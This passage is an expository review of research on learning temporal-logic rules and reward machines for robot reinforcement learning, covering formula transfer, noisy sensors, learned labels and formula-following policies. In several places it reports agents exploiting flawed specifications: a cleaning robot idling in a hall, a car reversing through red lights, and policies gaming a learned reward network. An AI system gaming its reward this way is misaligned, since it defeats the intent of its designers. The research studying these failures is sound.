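To separate the two, the researchers took one learned formula per task and collected 1,000 runs that obeyed it. They then counted how many of those runs broke the true rule:

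| Task | Runs that obeyed the learned formula but broke the true rule |
|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 1.3% |
| Navigation 2 | 18.5% |
| Wiping | 0% |
| Peg | 11.2% |

The average is 7.8%, with a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points. Both figures cover only these four formulas, which the paper presents as examples, so they do not measure how much the other learned formulas varied. The drop from 63.3% to 11.2% on the peg suggests that the policy was a bigger problem than the formula. That would support the claim that formulas transfer, but a deployed robot would also be affected by the policy's failures.

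### A learned formula beside the true one

For the first navigation task, the two formulas are:

- **True:** (always red > 0.2) and (blue > 0.25 until green < 0.08)
- **Learned:** ((always red > 0.205) and blue > 0.267) until green < 0.081

Each colour name stands for the distance to the nearest region of that colour. The learned formula requires the agent to avoid red throughout the run, as the true rule does. It may seem to lift the ban once the agent reaches green, because "always red > 0.205" is now inside the "until". But this clause has to hold at every step before the agent reaches green, and at the first step it already covers the whole rest of the run.

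The exception is an agent that starts at green. It satisfies the "until" immediately, so the learned formula allows it to enter red. The learned thresholds for red and blue are also slightly stricter than the true ones, while the one for green is slightly looser. If an agent passes green at a distance of 0.0805, the learned formula allows it to enter blue, but the true rule still forbids it.

The second navigation task has a larger gap. Its learned formula is

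((eventually blue < 0.041) until green < 0.049) until red < 0.061.

This formula makes an agent that starts away from red go to red, then green, then blue, although the order seems wrong when the formula is read from the inside out. The exceptions are odd cases in which two regions are one step apart. An agent that starts at red satisfies the formula immediately, so it never has to visit green or blue.

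This loophole may account for some of the 18.5% of runs that broke the true rule. The average violation was 0.035 over all 1,000 runs, or about 0.19 per run that broke the rule. The learned thresholds differ from the true ones by only 0.001, so they cannot explain violations of that size. Cho and colleagues do not report what went wrong in these runs.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The large margin over the other methods is weaker evidence about transfer than it seems. All four true rules depend on history, but three of the five methods learn constraints on only the current state and action. Such a constraint cannot forbid blue before the agent reaches green and allow it afterwards, for the same reason that a Markovian reward cannot express the rule about drying off. These methods also had high violation rates in the training environments, so they had little correct knowledge to transfer.

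The two other methods can represent some history through their sub-policies, but they had to learn the task's reward as well as its restrictions. They received extra features to help, whereas ILCL received the reward itself. The true rules also suited ILCL because the experimenters wrote them in the language it searches, with the same kind of predicates.

A more informative baseline would have been a numerical constraint with memory, such as a neural network that computes the penalty from the whole run so far. If it transferred as well as the formula, the formula's advantage would come from memory rather than logic. The experiment also did not compare ILCL with another method that learns formulas, so it does not show whether ILCL's free search works better than fitting a template.

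Cho and colleagues also scored the test runs against the same true formula and thresholds as the training runs. They therefore assumed that the right rule stays the same when the environment changes. That is reasonable for a ban on red regions, but not for a speed limit that drops at roadworks, where somebody would have to edit the formula.

### The peg on a real robot

The researchers then took the formula for the peg task from simulation to a real robot arm with seven joints. They tilted the hole by 90°, 60° and −25°, all outside the training range, and the arm inserted the peg each time while keeping it in contact with the hole. They report these trials as demonstrations and give no success or violation rates.

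The robot needed a new policy for each hole. Training took four hours and up to 10,000 steps of real movement, which is about 33 minutes of motion at five actions per second. A transferred formula saves people from giving new demonstrations and writing a new rule, but the robot still has to practise. It can break the rule while practising, which matters if a violation could damage something.

### Measuring from the hole instead of the table

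The peg formula still worked after a 90° change in the hole's angle, largely because the experimenters measured the positions and angles of the peg and the gripper relative to the hole. For example, one learned condition requires the peg to tilt by more than 34.68° relative to the hole at some point. This condition describes the same movement relative to the hole, whatever the hole's own angle.

If the experimenters had measured the angle from the table instead, a formula with slightly looser thresholds might still have fitted the demonstrations, because the hole tilted by at most 10° in training and the two measurements never differed by more than that. But with the hole tilted by 90°, the same angle would describe a very different movement, and the learned formula would be wrong even though only the task's orientation had changed.

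The other tasks used similar variables. In navigation, the agent received the distance and direction to the nearest region of each colour, so "avoid red" applied to any number of red regions anywhere. A formula with fixed coordinates, such as "x > 0.3", would have failed if a region moved. In wiping, the variables included the contact force and the roller's position relative to the start and end points. Both keep their meaning on wavy ground. But the pedestrian-crossing formula measured time from the start of the run, so its time windows would be wrong if the crossing moved.

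People, rather than the algorithm, chose all these variables. Cho and colleagues gave every method the same features related to the true rules, so the choice does not explain why ILCL did better than the other methods. But the experimenters had already done part of the work of transfer, because they knew which changes were coming and could pick measurements that those changes would not affect.

Connecting a formula's predicates to a new environment is easy to overlook because it usually happens outside the formula. *Do It for HER* (2026), a paper on a richer temporal logic for rewards, points out that most research treats the labelling function as a black box. Someone who reads "at the charger" in a formula therefore cannot tell whether that predicate will still work in another building.

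### A sensor that is right 99% of the time

In the simulated tests, the program read distances and angles directly from the simulator. A real robot needs sensors or a trained classifier, both of which make errors. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a small error rate can matter.

Their example is an office of 108 tiles, two of which have coffee machines. A sensor detects coffee correctly 99% of the time when it is there and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other tiles. If the sensor reports coffee on a random tile, the probability that it is right is

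(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) = 0.65.

About a third of coffee detections are false alarms because so many tiles have no coffee. By the same calculation, a detection of the office desk, which occupies only one tile, has a 0.48 probability of being correct.

The probability that a coffee detection is correct depends on the environment as well as the sensor. If the robot moves to a building with four times as many tiles and still two coffee machines, this probability falls from 0.65 to 0.32. A program that accepts detections with a probability above one half should therefore accept a coffee detection in the first building and reject it in the second. If the program keeps using the figures from the first building, it will overestimate the probability and accept the detection in both.

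Parac and colleagues found that when detections were right 80% of the time, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every detection, so the program could not learn the task. Their own method uses no cut-off. It keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine, such as "65% likely to have coffee", and gives these probabilities to the policy.

The method also learns the reward machine itself from noisy runs. It samples ten possible versions of each run's labels according to their probabilities, then searches for a fairly simple machine that fits most of them. It can ignore versions that do not fit, but incurs a penalty for doing so. A method that assumes perfect labels has to fit every sensor error as if it were part of the task.

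The experiments used office grids and a simulated pool of moving coloured balls. In most of the tests, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy. The method did about as well as a correct, hand-written reward machine, except on the hardest office task with detections that were right 80% of the time. An older method that assumes perfect labels did well on nearly all the tasks without noise but much worse with noise. On the map with two coffee machines, the 80% figure corresponds to about one wrong reading in 200, so the sensor is better than the figure suggests.

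With sensors that were 80% accurate, the agent learned to visit up to three places in order. Its performance fell at four places and collapsed at five, because the chance of a successful run with no labelling errors shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer.

A correct specification is not always the best one to train on. When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct one, so someone who chose between them by reading them would have picked the worse one for this robot. Under the correct machine, small probabilities of false detections added up until the program treated the task as finished and ended the episode too early. This error accumulated more slowly under the learned machine.

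The method still relies on an error-free signal from the environment showing when an episode has ended and whether the agent succeeded. A robot that arrives in a new building with only a formula and its sensors may have no such signal to reveal its labelling errors.

### Counting the same mistake twice

Keeping probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels can cause errors when an agent treats related events as independent. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot but cannot reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. The robot assigns one tile a 30% chance of containing gold. If it digs there twice and treats the digs as independent, it calculates a 51% chance of having gold. After k digs the calculated chance is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, or 83% after five. The true chance stays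 at 30%, because either every dig at that tile yields gold or none does.

Agents learned to exploit this error. In a simulated house, a cleaning robot had to make sure that three kitchen chores were done, but it couldn't see the kitchen from the hall. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already. The program treated every step as a new one-in-three chance, so after ten steps in the hall it calculated a 98% chance that each chore was done. The robot stayed in the hall and never cleaned the kitchen.

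Yes-or-no labels led to a different failure. In a driving task, the agent could see a traffic light only when it faced forwards. If it reversed through the junction, the light was less likely to be red than not, so the labelling function recorded that the agent had not run a red light. The agent learned to reverse through the junction even when the light was red. The rule against running red lights was correct, but it had no effect because the labelling function missed the violation.

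Li and colleagues fixed these failures by training a network to estimate the reward machine's state from the whole history, so that it could learn which errors tend to occur together. Agents using this network did nearly as well as agents that received the true labels. But training the network requires true labels, and each network fits only one reward machine. A new task therefore requires a new network, which makes it less convenient to edit or reuse the specification.

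Parac and colleagues acknowledge that their method also treats repeated readings from the same place as independent. In their example, a robot that stays at one tile for three readings raises its belief that it has coffee from 65% to 96% without learning anything new. They found that this had little effect in practice, but it can be serious when waiting or repeating an action carries little penalty, as with the agents in the kitchen and the gold mine.

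Some specifications use graded labels, where a number between 0 and 1 expresses how far a predicate holds. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) builds programs that turn such labels into a steady stream of rewards. As with robustness, the score of an "always" rule is its lowest value at any step, so one false reading can keep the score low for the rest of the run. If the rule is "never touch the vase" and the sensor wrongly reports a contact of 0.9 at the second step, the score stays at or below 0.1 however careful the robot is afterwards.

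### Learning the labels

If the old labelling function does not work in a new environment, one option is to train another. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) does this without telling the agent what any image shows. The agent knows the formula for each task, sees images and receives a reward of 1 when it satisfies the formula or −1 when it can no longer satisfy it.

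A neural network guesses the label of each image. The program runs these guesses through the formula's automaton to calculate the reward that should follow. If the actual reward differs, at least one guess was probably wrong, and training adjusts the network. The formula therefore helps the agent learn to recognize the predicates in images.

Rewards alone may not determine which label belongs to which object. Suppose the only task is to visit an egg and a pickaxe in either order. A network that labels the egg "pickaxe" and the pickaxe "egg" still predicts every reward correctly. The mistake shows only when the agent gets another formula, such as "egg first, then pickaxe". Pannacci and colleagues therefore trained on 10,000 different formulas, which leaves far fewer wrong labelings that fit the rewards.

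They tested the method in a grid world and on a continuous plane with coloured zones, with a new random layout in each episode. The table compares the average reward with that of an agent that knew the true labels:

| Tasks | Learned labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, visits in order | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Grid, visits in order and one thing to avoid | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Plane, visits in order | 0.999 | 0.999 |
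| Plane, visits in order and one thing to avoid | −0.008 | 0.002 |

The labels were over 95% correct on the plane, even for the tasks in the last row. The agents also failed on those tasks when given the true labels, so the difficulty lay in finding a policy. Good labels are therefore necessary for transfer but not sufficient.

The layouts changed between episodes, but the objects always looked the same, so the experiment does not show whether the network would recognise an egg drawn in a different style or under different lighting. After such a change, the agent could relearn the labels, but only if it still received correct rewards.

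Another approach is to learn the labels from recorded runs annotated with the predicates that hold at each step. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) trained a labelling network this way and had the agent calculate its own rewards from the network's output. For comparison, they trained another network to predict each task's rewards directly from the same recordings. In a robot simulation with drawers and boxes, policies trained on the predicted rewards scored highly by that network's estimate but earned almost no true reward. Policies trained on the learned labels did much better.

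Learned labels can still go wrong in the same way, because training pushes the policy towards whatever satisfies the labelling network. Li and colleagues warn that a formal language is unambiguous only when its predicates are clear.

General-purpose models can provide labels without any training data. In the 2024 study of noisy reward machines, GPT-4o received pictures of the driving task and had to name the colour of the agent's cell. Its answers were nearly as useful as those of a network trained on true labels. Recognising a coloured square in a clean drawing is easy, but current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, and a person can describe a new predicate to them in a sentence.

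### Predicates that change meaning or are missing

A labelling function can work perfectly and still give the formula the wrong meaning. The peg formula counts the peg as touching the hole if the distance between them is below 0.0072. That threshold may be right for the peg in the experiment, but with a peg of another shape, the same reading might leave a visible gap, and the robot could satisfy the formula without keeping contact. The variable would have the same name and the sensor would be accurate, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

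Even a predicate that looks simple can fail in a new environment. "At the charger" may be implemented as "on a yellow tile" in one building, and the next building may use yellow to mark wet floors. A robot that carried over the formula "eventually at the charger" with this implementation would then head for wet floors. A person who checked only the formula would miss the error, which is in the code or network that evaluates the predicate.

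Noise tends to produce inconsistent readings. Parac and colleagues describe a method by Verginis and colleagues that uses these inconsistencies to update its labelling function as the agent explores, and restarts learning the reward machine if the labels have changed a lot. The method has to recognise when the agent returns to a state, which is difficult when positions vary continuously.

If a predicate is missing from the vocabulary, the agent's sensor readings will not reveal it. Suppose the navigation environment gains a black region that destroys the robot. The agent receives no distance to anything black, so a person would have to provide a way to detect the region as well as add a clause to the formula. The wheeled robot's formula would need only a new clause, because the robot already measured its distance to the obstacle that the formula left out.

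Programs that invent their own predicates could in principle discover such a distinction. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) notes that most earlier methods need either the formula or the labels in advance, and presents one that learns an automaton from raw observations without either. Its symbols stand for whatever patterns helped explain the rewards, and nobody has named them. A person has to work out what each symbol refers to before they can check such an automaton or judge whether it suits another building.

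## Reusing a learned specification on a different task

When the task changes, and not just the environment, the old formula is usually wrong, but parts of the earlier work may still be useful. Suppose a robot has learned to collect coffee and take it to an office, and now has to collect post and take it to reception. It could keep the formula's template and fill in the new places, or start from its old value estimates, which predict how much reward each action will bring in each state. If its policy accepts any formula as an instruction, somebody only has to supply the new one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues instead proposed joining a learned rule to another with "and", which keeps the old rule whole.

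### Two tasks with the same structure

Xu and Topcu (2019), in *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning*, reused both a template and the values learned with it. In their first test, a robot on a nine-by-nine grid begins by learning a source task, in which it has to reach a green region, stay there for at least 4 time units and then reach a yellow region, all within 40 time units. In the target task, the regions are in other places and the robot has to stay in the green one for 5 time units. The robot doesn't know where the regions are. It receives a reward of 100 at the end if it succeeded and −10 if it didn't.

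The robot spent 10,000 episodes on each task to collect data. It succeeded 46 times on the source task and 19 times on the target task. From these successes and 200 failures per task, a program inferred two formulas:

- **Source:** eventually[1,15] always[0,4] green, and eventually[21,39] yellow
- **Target:** eventually[5,18] always[0,5] green, and eventually[24,39] yellow

"Eventually[1,15] always[0,4] green" means that the robot enters the green region at some time from 1 to 15 and stays for 4 time units. The program also had to infer where the four regions were, and it located three exactly and the fourth approximately.

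The program chooses between formulas by scoring each on the share of runs it classifies correctly, plus a small bonus that is larger for formulas that random runs seldom satisfy. This is much like the score used by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. In this test, a formula that one random run in a thousand satisfies gets a bonus of about 0.002. Classifying one more of the 219 target runs correctly adds over twice as much, so the bonus mainly breaks ties.

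Xu and Topcu call two formulas structurally equivalent if they have the same number of alternatives joined by "or", the same number of clauses in each alternative, and the same temporal operators in the same places. The regions and times can differ. A target formula is structurally transferable from a source formula if the two are structurally equivalent, or if the target formula consists of several alternatives that are each structurally equivalent to the source formula. Two tasks are logically transferable if such a pair of formulas exists for them, where each formula has no more than four clauses and correctly classifies at least 95% of the labelled runs from its task.

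The two formulas above pass this test, because each joins an "eventually always" clause and an "eventually" clause with "and". To find the match, the program keeps only the operators from the source formula and fits new regions and times to the target runs. Xu and Topcu did not compare this with inferring the target formula from scratch, so their results do not show how much reusing the operators helped.

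### A pair that does not match

In the second test, the robot collects rewards in green regions but must keep returning to a blue one. The source task, on a five-by-five grid, requires a return every 8 time units. The target task, on a seven-by-seven grid, has two blue regions, and the robot must return to the same one every 10 time units. The program inferred:

- **Source:** always[0,25] eventually[0,8] blue
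- **Target:** (always[0,40] eventually[0,10] first blue) or (always[0,40] eventually[0,10] second blue)

Each alternative in the target formula has the same structure as the source formula, so this pair matches too. But the definition works in only one direction, so if the robot learned the task with two blue regions first, the formula for one region would not be structurally transferable from the formula for two.

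Take the green-and-yellow task as the source and the task with two blue regions as the target. Their formulas differ in both the number of clauses and the operators. The source formula has two clauses, "eventually always" and "eventually", while each alternative in the target formula has only one, "always eventually". The program would first try to explain the target runs as "stay in one region, then reach another". If that failed, it would try two such alternatives joined by "or", which would reach the limit of four clauses. If that also failed, it would transfer nothing.

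Xu and Topcu did not test a mismatched pair, so it is unclear how reliably the program would reject one. The 95% requirement is also weak when successes are rare. In the first target task, a formula that rejected all 200 failures would need to accept only 9 of the 19 successes, so a template that misses half of the ways to succeed could pass.

### Copying the values

The program builds an automaton with clocks from the formula, then trains the agent on its position, the automaton state and the clock readings. The agent still receives the task's own rewards. The formula only determines what the agent remembers, so a bad formula makes learning harder but does not change the objective.

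The program gives the agent a head start by copying values from the source task. For each state in the target task, it finds the region the robot has to reach next and the matching region in the source task. It then picks the source state with the matching automaton state, the closest clock readings and the tile with the most similar position relative to the centre of its region. The target state starts with the values of that source state.

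The inferred yellow regions are centred at (7.5, 6.5) in the source task and (5.5, 1.5) in the target task. A target robot at (2, 2) that has finished with green is therefore 3.5 tiles to the left of the yellow centre and half a tile above it. The source tile (4, 7) has the same position relative to the source's yellow centre. Moving right leads to yellow from both tiles, so the copied values are useful.

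The match is poor just after the robot has finished in the target's green region. The tile that corresponds to (5, 6) would be (7, 11), which is outside the source grid. The program instead uses the nearest edge tile, which is in or next to the source's yellow region. The values copied from there suit a robot that has almost arrived, but the target robot still has four tiles to go, so further training has to correct them.

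### How much training the transfer saved

The table shows how many episodes the agents needed on average to reach the best policy, over ten simulated runs:

| Agent | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| No formula, remembers its last five states | 834,590 | Not within 2 million |
| Formula inferred without the bonus | Not within 2 million | Not within 2 million |
| Formula inferred with the bonus | 13,850 | About 6,000 |
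| The same formula and copied values | 2,220 | About 6,000 |

Xu and Topcu summarise these results as up to a tenfold gain in sample efficiency from the formula and up to another tenfold from the copied values, depending on how similar the tasks are. In the first test, the gains were about 60-fold and sixfold, respectively. The count of 2,220 must exclude the 10,000 episodes that the robot spent collecting data on the target task. If the count of 13,850 also excludes them, the totals are 12,220 and 23,850, so the copied values saved about half the episodes. These totals don't include training on the source task.

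The comparison without a formula is also weak, because the agent stores only five states and has no record of what it did before those. A neural network with a longer memory might have narrowed the gap.

In the first test, the formula inferred without the bonus required the robot to stay in the green region for only 4 time units and had a strip along one edge of the grid in place of the yellow region. For the first 50,000 episodes, an agent using this formula learned faster than one without a formula, but it never reached the best policy. The formula inferred with the bonus worked, even though the bonus was tiny compared with the score for correct classification.

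The apparent benefit of copied values also depends on how it is measured. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) lists three measures: performance before any further training, time to reach a threshold, and total reward relative to an agent that starts from scratch. In Xu and Topcu's second test, the agent with copied values first exceeded a total reward of 1,000 after 610 episodes, while the agent without them took 1,540. But both agents took equally long to reach the best policy.

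Values can also be transferred between automata that have no time windows. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) copies them between equivalent states of successive reward machines while learning a single task, and suggests doing the same between tasks. In *RLAF* (2025), an agent trained with a small reward for each completed subgoal teaches agents in new or larger environments with the same subgoals.

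### Rules about kinds of objects

A specification is easier to reuse if it refers to kinds of objects instead of individual ones. In *FORM*, Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025) learned reward machines whose transitions can include "all" and "any". One of their tasks was to visit every yellow checkpoint on a grid and then go to the goal. An ordinary reward machine needs a state for each set of checkpoints that the agent may have visited, which means 4 states for two checkpoints and 64 for six. A transition labelled "all yellow checkpoints visited" reduces this to two states for any number of checkpoints, one for visiting them and one for going to the goal.

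The machine, learned from an agent's own runs with two yellow checkpoints, was reused on tasks with four and six. Each machine state had its own policy. The policy for visiting the checkpoints needed further training, but the policy for going to the goal was kept unchanged. The agent learned both new tasks much faster than one that started from scratch.

The "all" transition simplifies the machine more than the task, because the policy still has to know which checkpoints it has visited. It receives a yes-or-no flag for each one, and six flags have 64 combinations. Ardon and colleagues tested this transfer on a single simulated grid. In another of their tasks, the agent could visit any green checkpoint except number 12. The machine for that task would be harder to reuse, because number 12 may be a different object on another map or may not exist.

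### Policies that follow new formulas

A policy can also take the formula as input, so that it can attempt a new task without further training. In *Encoding formulas as deep networks*, Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020) built a neural network whose parts mirror the structure of the formula and tested it on unseen LTL formulas in a symbolic domain and a Minecraft-like game. LTL2Action (Vaezipoor et al., 2021) instead feeds the formula to a network as a tree of operators and predicates. After each step, it rewrites the formula to show what remains to be done. For example, once the agent has reached A, "eventually (A and eventually B)" becomes "eventually B".

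The network in LTL2Action has to learn what "eventually" and "until" mean. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, avoid this by translating the formula into an automaton first. Their program lists the routes through the automaton that satisfy the formula and writes each route as a series of steps. Each step has a set of labels to reach and a set to avoid. Take the formula

(eventually green or eventually yellow) and always not blue.

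The specification gives two routes, one to green and one to yellow, and both must avoid blue. The policy network receives one route at a time. A second network estimates how well the policy would do on each route, and the program chooses the one with the higher estimate. If blue lies in front of green, the agent goes to yellow.

Training doesn't require any formulas. In each episode, the agent gets a random series of steps to complete. It receives a reward of 1 for completing the series and −1 for touching something it should avoid. The series become longer and harder as the agent improves.

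Two later methods change what the network receives. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) introduces GenZ-LTL, which shows the policy only the current step. Where the sensors allow it, GenZ-LTL also reduces the policy's observations to the distances to what it must reach and what it must avoid, so the policy doesn't have to learn about each colour separately. If the agent takes too long over a step, the program switches to another step that would also make progress. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces StructLTL, which gives the network the whole route but shortens its description. For example, if "a", "a and b", "a and d" and "a, b and d" would all complete a step, the network receives the single condition "a and not c".

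Each paper tested its method on formulas that an agent can satisfy in a finite number of steps:

| Method | What the policy receives | Formulas tested | Success rate per formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLTL | A whole route, as sets of labels | 16 | 86–100% |
| GenZ-LTL | The current step | 16 | 93–100% |
| StructLTL | A whole route, as short conditions | 18 | 80–99% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the formulas and environments differ. LTL2Action succeeded 7% to 100% of the time on the formulas used to test DeepLTL, and DeepLTL succeeded 71% to 97% of the time on those used to test GenZ-LTL.

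An agent that considers only its current step can make a later step impossible. Jackermeier and colleagues built an environment where all the green zones disappear once the agent enters a purple one, so such an agent may cross purple and then be unable to reach green. On the three formulas that required planning ahead, GenZ-LTL succeeded 49% to 65% of the time and StructLTL 92% to 94%.

These tests used new formulas built from familiar predicates. An agent trained with green, yellow and blue zones can follow new instructions about those colours, but not an instruction to find a brown zone. Combining familiar predicates in new ways can also be hard. In a simulated warehouse, Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents on conditions with at most two parts, then tested them on conditions with three, such as being in region A with both a crate and a vase. On six such tasks, StructLTL succeeded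 77% to 97% of the time and DeepLTL 4% to 78%.

All three papers used simulated environments and assumed a correct labelling function. The environments included a grid of letters, a robot driving between coloured zones, a flat plane with overlapping regions, and the warehouse.

### Giving such a policy a learned formula

People usually write the formulas for these policies. In the tests of DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL and StructLTL, the researchers wrote the formulas or generated them from simple patterns rather than learning them from demonstrations. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) comes closer to combining learned specifications with these policies. A robot learns separate behaviours and their effects from demonstrations, and the automaton for a new formula then determines which behaviour to use next. But the formula is still supplied at the time of use, not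 learned from the demonstrations.

A learned formula would not always fit such a policy. The thresholds that Cho and colleagues learned, such as a distance to red of more than 0.205, would not match a policy trained only on whether the agent is inside a red zone. Liu and colleagues' crossing formula also has time windows, which LTL lacks. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) handles time windows by turning a formula into a schedule. For example, "reach A and reach B at some time from 0 to 160" may become "reach A at time 35 and B at time 120". However, it trains a policy for one given formula, so a new formula requires more training.

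Even when the predicates fit the new task, the policy would follow the formula's mistakes. With the driving automaton that Araki and colleagues learned, for example, it would search for a green light on a road without any. Methods that choose the most promising route may also favour loopholes, since a mistaken alternative in the learned formula can be easier to satisfy than the intended one. A success rate of 99% would then mean that the agent nearly always satisfied the wrong formula.

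### When reuse does harm

Negative transfer occurs when an agent does worse with knowledge from an earlier task than it would without it. *Cross-Domain Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Target Apprentice* (2018) gives an example that does not involve formulas. An agent learned to balance a pendulum upright, then had to do it again with the controls reversed. An existing transfer method needed far more experience on the second task than learning from scratch did. The paper's method, which adapts the old policy to the new dynamics, avoided this problem.

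A specification such as "always keep the pendulum upright" would still have been correct with the controls reversed; only the knowledge of how to satisfy it was wrong. Xu and Topcu's test for logical transferability would not detect the reversal, because it compares formulas, not the effects of actions. It would also miss a wall between the robot and the yellow region. The program copies values by relative position, so the copied values would send the robot straight into the wall until further training corrected them.

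The opposite can happen when a learned rule was only a habit of the demonstrator. For example, Shah and colleagues' dinner-table formula had an extra clause that required placing the fork before the spoon. The clause does little harm when both are available. But if a robot reuses it for another meal while the forks are still in the dishwasher, the robot has to wait for them before placing the spoons, even though the order doesn't matter to anyone.

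Methods that allow for errors in the recordings can still learn formulas that include the demonstrators' habits. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) considers slightly altered versions of each recorded run and requires the formula to fit at least one of them. This helps when a sensor misreads a step. But if every demonstrator habitually puts the fork down first, a formula that requires this order fits accurate recordings perfectly. Demonstrations in which the order varies would rule out that formula, as would a person labeling a spoon-first run as acceptable.

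Further training can correct bad values if the agent receives the new task's true reward, as it did in Xu and Topcu's tests. But if a mistaken rule supplies the reward, more training won't fix the rule. The robot with the spoons would be rewarded for waiting, so more practice would only make it better at following the habit.
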